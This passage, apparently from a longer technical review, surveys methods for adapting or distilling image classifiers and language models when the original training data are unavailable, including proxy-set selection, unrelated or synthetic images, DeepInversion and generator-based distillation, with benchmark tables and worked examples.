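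Ding, Sheng and colleagues blame the imbalance, and a simple calculation supports them. Given 1,000 photographs of cars and 1,000 of trucks, a source model might label all the cars correctly but only 100 of the trucks, so that 1,900 photographs have the label "car". If a user randomly keeps the same share of each predicted class, only 10% of the trucks in the set have the right label, and a student will learn to call trucks cars. If the user instead draws 50 photographs from each predicted class, the "car" group contains about 26 cars and 24 trucks, and the "truck" group contains 50 trucks. Many labels are still wrong, but most of the trucks in the set (about 68%) now have the right one.

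Confident selection helps if it removes the mislabelled trucks. But even if it removed them all and kept 950 real cars and 50 real trucks, trucks would make up only 5% of the set. If a model trained on balanced data gave a photograph a 50% probability of being a truck, a model trained on this set would give it about 5%. Confident selection can therefore do worse than random selection even when the confident labels are right. The problem was probably severe in this experiment, since the unadapted model recognised only 4.5% of the knives and 7.2% of the trucks.

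The entropy rule scores 84.1% in Du and colleagues' paper and 72.6% in *ProxyMix*, partly because the rules keep different amounts of data, but the training also differs. Du and colleagues add one loss that pushes the model to use all the classes about equally, which counteracts an imbalanced set, and another that keeps it close to the source classifier. Without either loss or the discriminator, their method scores 77.6%, much nearer to the *ProxyMix* figure. Their source model was also somewhat better, at 46.6% against 41.9%.

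Another *ablation* in the same paper by Ding, Sheng and colleagues shows how much proxy sets contribute. Training the source model on the 600 selected images alone raised accuracy on VisDA from 41.9% to 69.6%. Leaving out the proxy set and only blending the other target images with one another gave 84.9%. The best proxy set therefore added 0.8 points to the method, and the entropy-selected one lowered accuracy by more than 12. On Office-Home the proxy set was much more useful, raising the method's accuracy from 65.8% to 72.8%.

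Selecting equal numbers from each class is also a guess about the right proportions. The guess helps on VisDA because its score gives every class equal weight. One site in the tuberculosis study had 11.4 normal films for every diseased one, so a batch of 124 films from that site would include about 10 with the disease. A rule that selected 50 films as tuberculosis from that batch would get at least 40 wrong.

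*SIDE* (2023) also objects that errors among entropy-selected labels accumulate during training, and that prototype-based selection ignores the gradual shift in the features as the new model learns. The second objection applies to *ProxyMix*, which chooses its images once, before training starts. Kim, Hong and colleagues avoid that problem by choosing again with the adapted model, but that model's mistakes then influence the next selection.

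### Estimating the source instead of selecting it

One alternative is to estimate the distribution of the source features and draw artificial ones from it. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Distribution Estimation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume that each class's source features follow a multivariate normal distribution. They give the mean the direction of the class's weight vector and the length of the average target feature vector. They estimate the covariance, which describes how the features spread, from confidently labelled target images. They then train the network to align the real target features with the artificial ones.

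This approach reached 86.5% on VisDA. The resulting set contains features rather than inputs, so it is not a proxy set in the usual sense, and a user could not train a network of a different design on it from scratch.

The paper also helps show how strict a confidence filter should be. When the researchers selected images by the model's top probability, a threshold of 0.975 gave an average of 66.7% on three Office-Home tasks, and 0.875 gave 73.2%. On VisDA, varying the threshold between 0.85 and 0.975 changed the result by only half a point. A strict filter still leaves plenty of VisDA's 55,000 photographs, whereas Office-Home has only 15,500 images spread over four styles and 65 classes. For the smaller benchmarks, the final threshold for the researchers' own clustering rule accepts any image within about 102 degrees of its class centre, so it excludes very little.

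### Whether the substitute matches the source

None of these results shows directly that the selected images resemble the source data. Higher accuracy on the target data is weak evidence of this, because random images raise accuracy nearly as much as selected ones in Du and colleagues' method.

Du and colleagues do report a measure of distance between domains, the *A-distance*:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell two domains apart. The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it never errs. On a task with two collections of handwritten digits, their method ended with a smaller distance than SHOT, an earlier method that relabels the target images by clustering.

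But that comparison is between the true source data and the target data after adaptation. It suggests that the adapted network computes similar features for both, but does not show whether the selected 10% were any closer to the source than the other 90%. The researchers could have tested this by training the same kind of classifier on the selected images and the source images, using the frozen model's features, and repeating this with a random 10%. Such a test is easy on benchmarks, where the source images are still available, so it is a little surprising that neither this paper nor *ProxyMix* reports one. Ding, Sheng and colleagues do compare label accuracy, and find that their proxy sets on Office-Home have more accurate labels than entropy-selected ones. Accurate labels are useful, but they do not show that the selected images resemble the source, since a correctly labelled photograph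 can look nothing like a synthetic image.

Ding, Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared their estimated covariance for each VisDA class with that of the true source features. The difference shrank early in training and then stayed small, which supports the estimate. But covariance describes the spread of the features, not their location, and the match was poorer at the start, when a user would have only the frozen source model.

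The evidence on location is less favourable. When the researchers replaced their estimate of the source mean with the average features of the confident target images, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 68.8% on VisDA, but only from 73.9% to 72.5% on three Office-Home tasks. This evidence is indirect, because changing the mean also changes what the network trains towards. Still, it suggests that with a shift as large as the one from synthetic images to photographs, even the confident target images are some way from the source.

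### Substitute domains in 2025 and 2026

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, select source-like examples by agreement between predictions instead of an entropy threshold. An extra module in their network makes its own predictions from the intermediate layers. If the module and the ordinary classifier lead to the same label for a target image, the image counts as "easy" and source-like. The other images take their labels from their nearest easy neighbours, and training then aligns them with the easy ones.

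The method scored slightly higher on VisDA than an improved version of SHOT on the same type of network, at 87.8% against 87.6%, and the scores on the smaller Office benchmark were 93.0% against 91.8%. The larger drawback for most users is that the extra module has to learn from the source data before those data become unavailable, so someone who inherits an ordinary classifier cannot add it. Shao and colleagues also assume that the easy images represent the source, and do not test this assumption separately.

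Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, reject substitute source domains, arguing that they leave the user with the same domain shift and that generating one can even widen it. They build a *pseudo-target domain* instead. The method keeps the model's labels for target images whose predictions have an entropy of at most 0.01, which requires a top probability of roughly 99.9%. It assigns the remaining images new classes in equal numbers, regardless of what they show. Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, then turns each of these into a picture of its new class while preserving the general look of the target data. For example, a photograph of a bottle might become a picture of an alarm clock in a similar style. The researchers train the model on the result and repeat the process with the improved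 model, ten times in all.

The results are much better than those of the selection methods, with 97.6% on VisDA and 91.2% on Office-Home. A stricter entropy threshold of 0.001 reduced the Office-Home figure to 80.7%, so keeping more of the images was again better.

As a replacement for the lost data, though, this set is different in kind, because the source model labels only the images that pass the threshold. The labels of the generated images are right only if Stable Diffusion depicts the classes accurately, which depends on its own training data. This is fine for someone who needs an accurate classifier of household objects at the new site, but it would not preserve the source model's particular boundary between two classes. A general image generator may also depict tuberculosis poorly.

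In object detection, a model must locate objects as well as name them, so a single summary for each class is too coarse. *PISA* (He, Yang and Wang, 2026) therefore estimates separate source-like features for every image. Its target images contain corruptions such as noise, blur or fog, and it tries to recover roughly the features that the detector would have computed for a clean version. The modules that do this learn from pairs of clean and corrupted images, about 25,000 in all, so the user needs clean photographs but not the detector's training set.

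The researchers then use the estimated features to train a small adapter inside the detector. On a corrupted version of the COCO benchmark, this raised one detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, from 20.5 to 23.1. They write that the estimated features cannot directly replace real source features but are good enough to guide the adaptation. Their evidence that the estimated and real features are alike is a two-dimensional plot in which features from corrupted images move towards those from clean ones. Such plots can distort distances, so this evidence is weaker than the covariance comparison of four years earlier.

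### When only the outputs are available

If the owner keeps the weights private and returns only probabilities, the user can still rank images by entropy, so Kim, Hong and colleagues' threshold and Du and colleagues' 10% rule remain usable for a first selection. The *ProxyMix* rule is not usable because it needs the weight vectors as well as the features. Without the weight vectors, the user also cannot use them to estimate the source distribution. Later steps that compare features can use the user's own network, but an image close to a prototype in that network may not be close to it in the source model.

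DINE, a black-box method that Liang, Hu and colleagues published in 2022, uses all the target images instead of selecting a subset. It distils the source model's outputs for these images into a new network, then fine-tunes that network on the target data without using the source model again. BETA, a later method, selects examples by dividing the target images into an easier and a harder part, according to how well a partly trained network fits the source model's labels. It therefore doesn't need access to the source model's internals.

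Selection becomes cruder as the model's owner returns less of its output. Suppose the model gives one image probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, so selecting for low entropy favours the first. If the owner returns only the top label and its probability, the two images rank equally, and ranking by entropy amounts to ranking by the top probability.

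If the service returns only the label, the user cannot rank examples by confidence but can still draw equal numbers at random from each predicted class. The VisDA ablations suggest that losing the ranking may not matter much. Du and colleagues' result fell by half a point without it, and in *ProxyMix* the roughly balanced random set beat the unbalanced set of confident examples by more than nine points.

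## Labelling unrelated or synthetic images

A source model will label any input of the right format, so a user who has no target data to select from, or too little to represent every class, can use unrelated photographs, computer-generated patterns, or images computed from the network itself. Most of these images belong to none of the source classes, but the source model's outputs for them can still help train a student. For example, a student can learn from a chest X-ray classifier's output for a photograph of a shoe.

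### Why a meaningless label is informative

Suppose the classifier computes two features of an image, a and b, and its log-odds of tuberculosis against normal are w₁a + w₂b. A student model computes the same features but has yet to learn the weights. For a photograph of a shoe, a = 1 and b = 0, and the classifier outputs an 88% probability of tuberculosis. That is absurd as a diagnosis, but it corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so w₁ = 2. For a photograph of a tree, a = 1 and b = 1, and the classifier outputs 27%, or log-odds of about −1, so w₂ = −3. The student can now reproduce the classifier's output for every X-ray film.

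Each label gives the value of the model's function at one point, but the points have to be well chosen. If b were 0 for every image, w₂ could not be worked out from any number of labels. Hard labels would also provide less information. "Tuberculosis" for the shoe and "normal" for the tree show only that w₁ is positive and w₁ + w₂ is negative, which is true of many classifiers. A real student must learn the features as well as the weights, so it needs far more images and may still be wrong on images that lie between them. The argument also fails if someone has built the teacher to give misleading labels outside its domain.

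Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy, then used it to label pictures of clothing. A student network of the same design, trained only on those labelled pictures, recognised 96.2% of digits.

Their explanation is that a teacher's outputs reflect how closely an image resembles each of its classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. A dog breed classifier will probably score an Arctic wolf higher as a husky than as a poodle, so the student can learn something about huskies from the wolf image. Other animals resemble no breed and serve as clear negatives.

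The drop in accuracy from teacher to student was larger on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a harder task. A teacher with 72.0% accuracy labelled photographs from another large collection, and the students trained on those labels reached 55.6% and 59.5%. Accuracy also fell when the student and teacher had different designs. On the digits, a fully connected student scored 84% with a fully connected teacher but only 68.6% with a convolutional teacher, even though the convolutional teacher was more accurate.

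### Which unrelated images work

Frank and Davis made the broadest comparison of replacement images. They trained ResNet50 teachers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, photographs of aircraft models, photographs of cat and dog breeds (Pets), and satellite images of land use (EuroSAT). Each teacher then labelled up to 50,000 images from each of many other sources, including the other five datasets, photographs of food, and ImageNet photographs, which the researchers divided into classes that overlap with the teacher's and classes that do not.

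They also used three kinds of synthetic image, none optimised for the teacher. The shader images are patterns rendered by 1,089 short graphics programs. The "leaves" images are random arrangements of circles, triangles and other shapes, each in one flat colour. For the noise images, they sampled every pixel from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the original data.

New students then trained for 400 epochs (passes through the images) on the teacher's soft labels alone. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet18 student on the teacher's own task.

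| Teacher's task | Original data | Unrelated ImageNet photos | Shaders | Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.98 | 94.69 | 94.02 | 92.08 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.35 | 76.66 | 73.27 | 66.02 | 22.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.14 | 59.44 | 56.89 | 28.03 | 5.37 |
| Aircraft | 89.62 | 83.91 | 69.21 | 40.71 | 1.11 |
| Pets | 86.80 | 85.01 | 72.59 | 42.19 | 3.43 |
| EuroSAT | 98.60 | 98.55 | 98.45 | 98.05 | 54.55 |

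Real photographs do not necessarily make useful training images. On CIFAR-10, replacing every photograph with a shader pattern lowered the student's accuracy by only two points, but replacing them with photographs of aircraft left it at 11.39%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

Shaders did much worse on the fine-grained tasks. Students trained on shader images recognised 69.21% of aircraft, against 89.62% for students trained on the original photographs. Telling similar airliners apart depends on small details, which random patterns presumably rarely vary in the right way.

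The number of images also mattered. For Pets, 50,000 ImageNet photographs of the same breeds gave 90.65%, better than the original data, which had only about 3,600 images. For aircraft, 50,000 unrelated photographs gave 83.91%, compared with 71.98% for 3,900 related ones.

### Measuring coverage

The aircraft photographs failed on CIFAR-10 for lack of coverage. Frank and Davis measure one part of coverage by counting how many images the teacher assigns to each class. If p is the list of shares assigned to the C classes, and H is the same function as in prediction entropy, the *relative entropy* of the counts is

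H(p) / log C

Relative entropy across classes is 1 when the model assigns equally many images to every class and 0 when it assigns them all to one class. A good set can have both low prediction entropy on most images and high relative entropy across classes.

Suppose the three-class X-ray classifier labels 50 images "normal", 30 "tuberculosis" and 20 "pneumonia". The relative entropy is 1.03 / 1.10 = 0.94. If the counts are 90, 9 and 1, it drops to 0.33.

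For the CIFAR-10 teacher, the best replacement scored 0.994, the shaders 0.939 and the aircraft photographs 0.116. The teacher would produce a score of 0.116 if it assigned 92.5% of the images to one class and the rest to a second. The most common class was presumably "airplane", and a student that learned to label every image "airplane" would have 10% accuracy.

A low value is therefore a useful warning, but the measure does not rank sets reliably. With the satellite teacher, Leaves images had a relative entropy of 0.653 and gave 98.05% accuracy, while aircraft photographs had 0.664 and gave 59.00%. The value can also be high when a class is missing. If a ten-class model spreads its labels evenly over nine classes and never uses the tenth, the relative entropy is still 0.95. The measure also does not account for duplicates, so a set with one image per class, each copied 5,000 times, would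 score 1.

This is why Frank and Davis want the images in each class not only to be balanced in number across classes, but also to span as much of that class's region as possible and to provide information about the borders between regions. Complex, varied images help with both coverage and borders. Frank and Davis tested these criteria separately with the CIFAR-10 teacher.

Class balance mattered only moderately. The researchers compared 20,000 shader images spread evenly across classes with 20,000 in a long-tailed distribution, where a few classes were common and many were rare. The even set gave 90.34% and the long-tailed set 88.93%. Mixup raised both figures and narrowed the gap to less than one percentage point. Uneven counts therefore seem tolerable if every class has a reasonable number of images.

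Diversity mattered far more. Without mixup or random distortions, the shader student reached only 31.84%. Mixup alone raised this to 92.20%, and adding strong distortions gave the 94.02% in the table. The original photographs depended much less on these changes and gave 87.33% unaltered. With the most extreme distortions, photographs and shaders gave almost the same accuracy (94.04% and 93.95%), probably because the distorted photographs no longer looked much like photographs.

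When the researchers replaced the soft labels with hard ones, students trained on the original photographs lost no accuracy, but the accuracy of students trained on shader images fell from 94.02% to 91.68%. This fits the example of the shoe and the tree, where the probabilities carried information that the top label did not.

The researchers also altered images to place them near the borders between the teacher's classes. Their attack changes an image slightly until the teacher's label flips to a chosen class, then keeps one version from just before the flip and one from just after. It also moves a copy of each further from the border, into the region of its own class. Adding these images raised the CIFAR-10 result for aircraft photographs from 11.39% to 88.14%. The attack also supplied images for classes that had hardly any, so nearness to a border was probably not the only reason for the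 improvement. It raised the shader result by only half a point, and the result was still poor when satellite images replaced the aircraft photographs (7.17% before, 10.74% after). Attacks of this kind normally need the teacher's gradients, so they are difficult to use through an interface that returns only labels.

### Stronger teachers are harder to copy

The results above come from ResNet50 teachers, which were no longer especially strong in 2024. Frank and Davis repeated some of the tests with two stronger teachers, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-S, and kept ResNet18 as the student.

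| Task | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, original data | Student, shaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 95.48% | 95.98% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T | 98.14% | 97.70% | 87.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S | 98.54% | 97.51% | 83.30% |
| Pets | ResNet50 | 91.39% | 86.80% | 72.59% |
| Pets | ConvNeXt-T | 94.03% | 86.15% | 32.76% |
| Pets | ViT-S | 93.59% | 84.90% | 26.02% |

With the original data, a better teacher helped on CIFAR-10 and did little harm on Pets. With shaders, it made the student worse on CIFAR-10 and drastically worse on Pets. With photographs of food, accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 93.24% to 72.60% with ViT-S and to 56.43% with ConvNeXt-T. The satellite task was the only one easy enough for shaders to stay close to the original data, with accuracy of about 98%.

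Training for 1,200 epochs instead of 400 raised the shader students of the two ViT-S teachers by over seven points each. Frank and Davis conclude that the choice of teacher affects how long distillation takes but not whether a replacement dataset is viable. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, where the longer run brought the student above 90%, but much less convincing for Pets, where the student was still roughly 50 points behind one trained on the original photographs for 400 epochs.

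It is also unclear whether the teacher's strength is the cause, since both of the better teachers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and differ more from the student in design than ResNet50 does. But many models whose training data are unavailable today are far larger than any of these, so the CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet50 are a poor guide to what to expect from them.

### A single photograph

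Although diversity matters, a single image can work surprisingly well. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, cut one large photograph into many crops, then rotated, sheared and recoloured them. A teacher labelled the results, and a new student learned from those labels alone. When the teacher and student had the same design, the student reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% from the original data.

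The method worked better when the photograph contained more detail. In a further test with a smaller student, a picture of many animals gave 66.12% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a city scene gave 64.85%. A Hubble telescope picture of mostly empty space gave 39.68%, and a noise image gave 19.50%. Across further images, accuracy rose roughly with the size of the compressed file, a crude measure of how much detail an image contains. Variety also helped with sound. For a student that identified languages, replacing one five-minute recording with a more varied one raised accuracy from 72.85% to 78.47%.

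On ImageNet, crops of the city photograph produced a student with 69.0% accuracy, half a point below its teacher. But the student was a much larger network than the teacher, so this was closer to copying a model than to compressing one. Training on hard labels instead gave 43.8%. As with shaders, a stronger teacher produced a worse student. A ResNet-50 student reached 66.2% when it learned from a ResNet-18 and 55.5% from another ResNet-50.

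The city photograph works well for a single image, but 1,000 relevant photographs work better. With ResNet-50 as the teacher, crops of the city photograph gave 45.6% after 50 epochs and crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9%. The same 1,000 photographs without this cropping gave 62.5%. Asano and Saeed also report a comparison in which the city crops did better than the ImageNet crops, but the two students in it had different teachers.

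### Recovering images from the network

A user who has the model's weights can also compute new images from them. The best-known method, DeepInversion, comes from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. It starts with random noise x̂ and a chosen class y. It then adjusts the pixels, leaving the network fixed, to minimise

L(x̂, y) + α₁R_TV(x̂) + α₂R_ℓ2(x̂) + α₃R_feature(x̂)

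The classification loss L is small when the network gives class y a high probability. R_TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, R_ℓ2 penalises large pixel values, and the α's set the weight of each penalty. An earlier method, DeepDream, used these terms. Its images had a low classification loss but looked unnatural and were of little use for distillation.

The new term, R_feature, uses a by-product of training. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and variance over a batch of images. During training these layers keep running averages of the means and variances, and the averages remain in the finished model. They are a rough statistical summary of the source data. DeepInversion penalises synthetic images whose features depart from it:

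R_feature(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − vₗ‖

Here μₗ(x̂) and σ²ₗ(x̂) are the means and variances of the features in layer l over the current batch of synthetic images, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored averages. If a layer had one feature with a stored mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.2, and the batch had a mean of 2.0 and variance of 0.1, that layer would add 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 to the penalty.

An adaptive version adds a fourth penalty, which is high when the teacher and the partly trained student give similar outputs. This steers the search towards images that the student does not yet label as the teacher does, which should improve coverage.

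On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added the loss terms one by one, using a ResNet-34 teacher (95.42% accurate) and a ResNet-18 student. With the classification loss alone, the student reached 13.61% accuracy. Adding the two pixel penalties raised this to 29.98%, the batch-normalisation term to 91.43%, and the disagreement term to 93.26%.

So nearly all of the improvement came from the stored averages. The method depends on this summary of the source data stored in the model, although it is usually called "data-free". Networks without batch normalisation, including most vision transformers and language models, store no such summary. The averages also pool all the classes, so they don't describe each class separately.

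Yin and colleagues then used the images to keep a network from forgetting old classes as it learned new ones. They added 200 bird species to a ResNet-18 that already recognised the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and mixed synthetic images of the old classes into the training. Afterwards the network scored 65.54% on the old classes, compared with 68.09% when they used real ImageNet photographs and 53.98% with a version of Learning without Forgetting, which uses no images of the old classes. The advantage over Learning without Forgetting disappeared in tests where the old and new classes were similar. They also found that the synthetic images had overly uniform colours and backgrounds, perhaps because a classifier keeps only the details needed for classification.

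### Training a generator

Solving a new optimisation problem for every batch is slow. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DAFL, which instead trains a second network, the *generator*, to turn random numbers into images. Once trained, the generator can produce as many images as needed with very little computation.

Generators usually learn by competing with a discriminator, a network that tries to distinguish their output from real images. With no real images available, DAFL uses the frozen teacher as a fixed discriminator. The generator's loss has three parts:

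- The *one-hot loss* is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and its own top label. It is low when the teacher's predictions are confident.
- The *activation loss* is low when the teacher's features are large, because real images tend to produce stronger responses than noise.
- The *information entropy loss* is low when the teacher's average output over a batch is spread evenly over the classes.

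The last part encourages the same class balance that Frank and Davis later measured, but computes it from probabilities instead of counts. It was essential on handwritten digits. Images from an untrained generator gave a student 88.01% accuracy. Training the generator with the one-hot loss alone reduced this to 78.77%, adding the balance loss raised it to 97.25%, and using all three losses gave 98.20%. Confident but unbalanced images were therefore worse than random ones, as in the *ProxyMix* comparison of selection rules.

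Generators can also fail for no obvious reason. Shin and Choi (2024), in *Teacher as a Lenient Expert*, trained two digit classifiers in the same way and to about the same accuracy. DAFL worked with one, but with the other the student stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

Shin and Choi argue that the one-hot loss favours images that are easy to classify, so the generator explores only a small part of each class and, in an extreme case, the student learns to put everything in one class. They propose removing that loss and using the teacher afterwards to discard poor images. For four of five CIFAR-10 teachers with the same design, images generated without the one-hot loss scored slightly better for realism and variety.

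The choice of student also matters. Fang, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, report 74.47% accuracy for DAFL on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. With a wide teacher and a much narrower student of another design, accuracy was 20.88%, although the same student reached 64.06% when distilled on the original data.

### Accuracy and cost compared with plain images

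Chen and colleagues thought synthesizing images was worthwhile even when a user could download photographs. With a CIFAR-10 teacher, their synthesis method, DAFL, gave 92.22% accuracy, compared with 90.65% for unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs, 28.29% for handwritten digits and 14.89% for noise.

But the DAFL student trained for 2,000 epochs, and the others apparently trained for 200. Frank and Davis later obtained 94.56% with CIFAR-100 photographs from a teacher of about the same accuracy, using mixup and 400 epochs. They obtained 69.24% even with noise. DAFL's lead over plain photographs therefore seems to have come from how the photographs were used.

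FastDFKD, a method by Fang and colleagues, synthesizes images with much less compute than DeepInversion, which starts each batch from noise and takes 2,000 steps. FastDFKD learns a generator to use as a common starting point. Images in one dataset share many textures, such as fur, so adapting the generator to each new batch takes only a few steps. After each batch, the method moves the starting point slightly towards the adapted generator.

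The table compares results for a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The first four rows come from Frank and Davis and the last four from Fang and colleagues, whose teachers had identical accuracies. CMI is an earlier method by the same first author as FastDFKD. The last column gives the GPU hours spent on synthesis for CIFAR-10, excluding student training.

| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Synthesis time |
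|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 95.53% | 79.03% | None |
| Tiny ImageNet photos | 94.81% | 76.24% | None |
| Shaders | 93.79% | 73.86% | None on the teacher |
| Crops of one photo of animals | 93.69% | 71.01% | None |
| DeepInversion | 93.26% | 61.32% | 42.1 hours |
| DAFL | 92.22% | 74.47% | 2.7 hours |
| CMI | 94.84% | 77.04% | 19.0 hours |
| FastDFKD, 10 steps | 94.05% | 74.34% | 0.3 hours |

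Ordinary photographs do about as well as the best synthetic images if Fang and colleagues' figures for CMI are right. Frank and Davis list CMI at only 82.40% on CIFAR-10 and 55.20% on CIFAR-100, which would put photographs well ahead of it. They also ran a newer generator method, Spaceship, which scored 95.19% on CIFAR-10 but only 73.40% on CIFAR-100, and took about 48 hours, compared with 2 for ordinary distillation.

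On ImageNet, results depend largely on which photographs the user has. Yin and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a new network of the same design. After 90 epochs, the new network reached 68.0% accuracy with 140,000 DeepInversion images and 72.3% with 127,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A longer run with mixup raised the DeepInversion result to 73.8%, but they report no equally long run with COCO.

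Fang and colleagues also distilled a ResNet-50 into another ResNet-50, but obtained only 55.74% using 1.8 million photographs of places. Crops of one city photograph gave about the same result, 55.5%, though the training differed. COCO has far fewer photographs than the places collection, but it shows many of the objects that ImageNet classes name, which probably explains why it works better.

Synthesis at this scale took a lot of compute. Yin and colleagues first needed 2,800 GPU hours for 215,000 images, then reduced this to about 260 GPU hours by starting at low resolution. FastDFKD made 140,000 images in 6.28 hours, and a student with the same design as the teacher reached 68.61% accuracy. The images were less useful for students of a different design. A ResNet-18 reached 53.45% and a small MobileNet 43.02%, although both can reach about 70% when trained on the real dataset.

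For most users, the sensible place to start is a varied collection of photographs, with mixup and long training. Synthesis makes more sense if no available images resemble the source data and the user has the pretrained model's weights. The published figures for both approaches are probably optimistic, because Yin and colleagues used the student's accuracy to choose how to weight the terms in their objective, and Frank and Davis chose the temperatures that worked best. A user without any source data could not tune the methods this way.

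### Learning about domains that the images do not show

Unrelated images are usually meant to imitate the missing data as closely as possible. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that images unfamiliar to the teacher can be useful even when some of its training data are available. Their student learns from several teachers in turn, with no access to earlier ones, as could happen if a company withdraws each version of its model when it releases the next.

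The main experiment used CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, each of which contains five narrower ones. The researchers divided the images into five domains, each with one narrow class from every broad class, so "fish" might mean sharks in one domain and trout in another. Each of the three teachers trained on domain 0 and on one domain of its own (1, 2 or 3). The student had unlabelled images from domain 0 and, in some runs, from domain 4, which no teacher had trained on.

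The table shows the student's accuracy on each domain after one epoch with each teacher.

| Student's images | Latest teacher | Domain 0 | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 0 only | Domains 0 and 1 | 93.25% | 37.80% | 45.30% | 36.90% |
| Domains 0 and 4 | Domains 0 and 1 | 96.35% | 77.15% | 48.95% | 48.45% |
| Domains 0 and 4 | Domains 0 and 2 | 96.35% | 43.30% | 80.10% | 46.55% |
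| Domains 0 and 4 | Domains 0 and 3 | 95.70% | 49.40% | 57.60% | 77.80% |

Adding domain 4 roughly doubled the student's accuracy on domain 1, although the student had no images from domain 1. Most of this 39-point gain must have come from the teacher rather than from having more varied images, because accuracy on domains 2 and 3, which the first teacher had not trained on either, rose by only 4 and 12 points.

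A likely reason is that the teacher's outputs for familiar images are nearly certain, so they reveal little beyond the top label. Its less certain outputs for unfamiliar images reveal more about the rest of its function. However, the student started from pretrained weights, so it may have been trained on images of similar animals and objects before distillation.

Accuracy on domain 1 fell to 43.30% after the second teacher, while accuracy on domain 0, which all the teachers shared, did not change. Accuracy on domain 2 also fell after the third teacher. The domain 4 images could not prevent this forgetting, because each new teacher relabelled them and the new labels no longer reflected what the previous teacher had learned.

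The extra images had to be reasonably close to the task to help. In a longer version of the experiment, the student's final average over domains 0 to 3 was 61.94% without extra images, 71.36% with domain 4, and 67.02% with photographs of birds. It was 59.78% with handwritten digits, but that result varied by almost nine points between runs, so it is unclear whether the digits lowered the average.

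Michel and colleagues suggest judging such images by the entropy of the teacher's predictions. In their tests, the distribution of entropies was flatter for more unrelated images. Measuring entropy needs no source data, and it complements the class histogram, which does not show how certain each prediction is. However, they support the method only with plots for a few datasets and do not show that it picks the best set in advance. They also warn that a student could learn unwanted knowledge from the teacher's labels on these images, much as hidden traits can pass through unrelated data.

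To reduce forgetting, they saved a copy of the student before each new teacher. They then trained the student to match the new teacher on all the images and the saved copy on the unfamiliar ones. In the longer experiment, this raised final accuracy on domain 1 from 48.55% to 70.71%. It lowered accuracy on domain 3, the most recent, from 84.77% to 73.65%, but the average rose by about five points.

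On DomainNet, a harder benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the method did slightly worse than matching the saved copy on all the images. The method also requires knowing which images are unfamiliar to every teacher, which is difficult when the developers have not disclosed their training data. Michel and colleagues suggest using private images or ones published after the teachers were trained.

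## Having a language model write and answer its own rehearsal examples

A language model can write the inputs of a proxy set as well as label them, whereas an image classifier can only label inputs it is given. This is useful to anyone who fine-tunes a released chat model, because the developer has often kept the model's *instruction data* private. These data pair requests with good answers, and the model learned to follow requests by training on them.

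In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning without rehearsal examples. They trained three chat models of roughly 4 billion parameters on short questions and answers about new facts, taken from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM3-3B, on the biomedical questions rose by 21 percentage points. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a required format, fell from 71% to 9%.

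Over the six combinations of model and subject, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points on average, while scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35. The researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each option, so the models did not have to write anything. The new training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models had learned to answer briefly. Their typical IFEval response shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, and SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

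Much of the damage from fine-tuning is to a model's behaviour, which a test of knowledge can miss. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites related work that found losses in multilingual robustness and in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The damage tends to be worse when the new data pull the model further from its earlier outputs. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 23 datasets. The further its outputs moved, measured by KL divergence, the less well it tended to keep its other abilities (rank correlation −0.85). When they used one set of mathematics problems and varied only the solutions, the model forgot least after training on its own solutions, checked for correctness.

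### What a model's own text represents

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Unlike a classifier, a language model therefore estimates how common each kind of text is.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, explain why training on a model's own text keeps the model in place. They give the original model p₀ nothing but the marker that opens a text and let it write. If p_θ is the model in training, then

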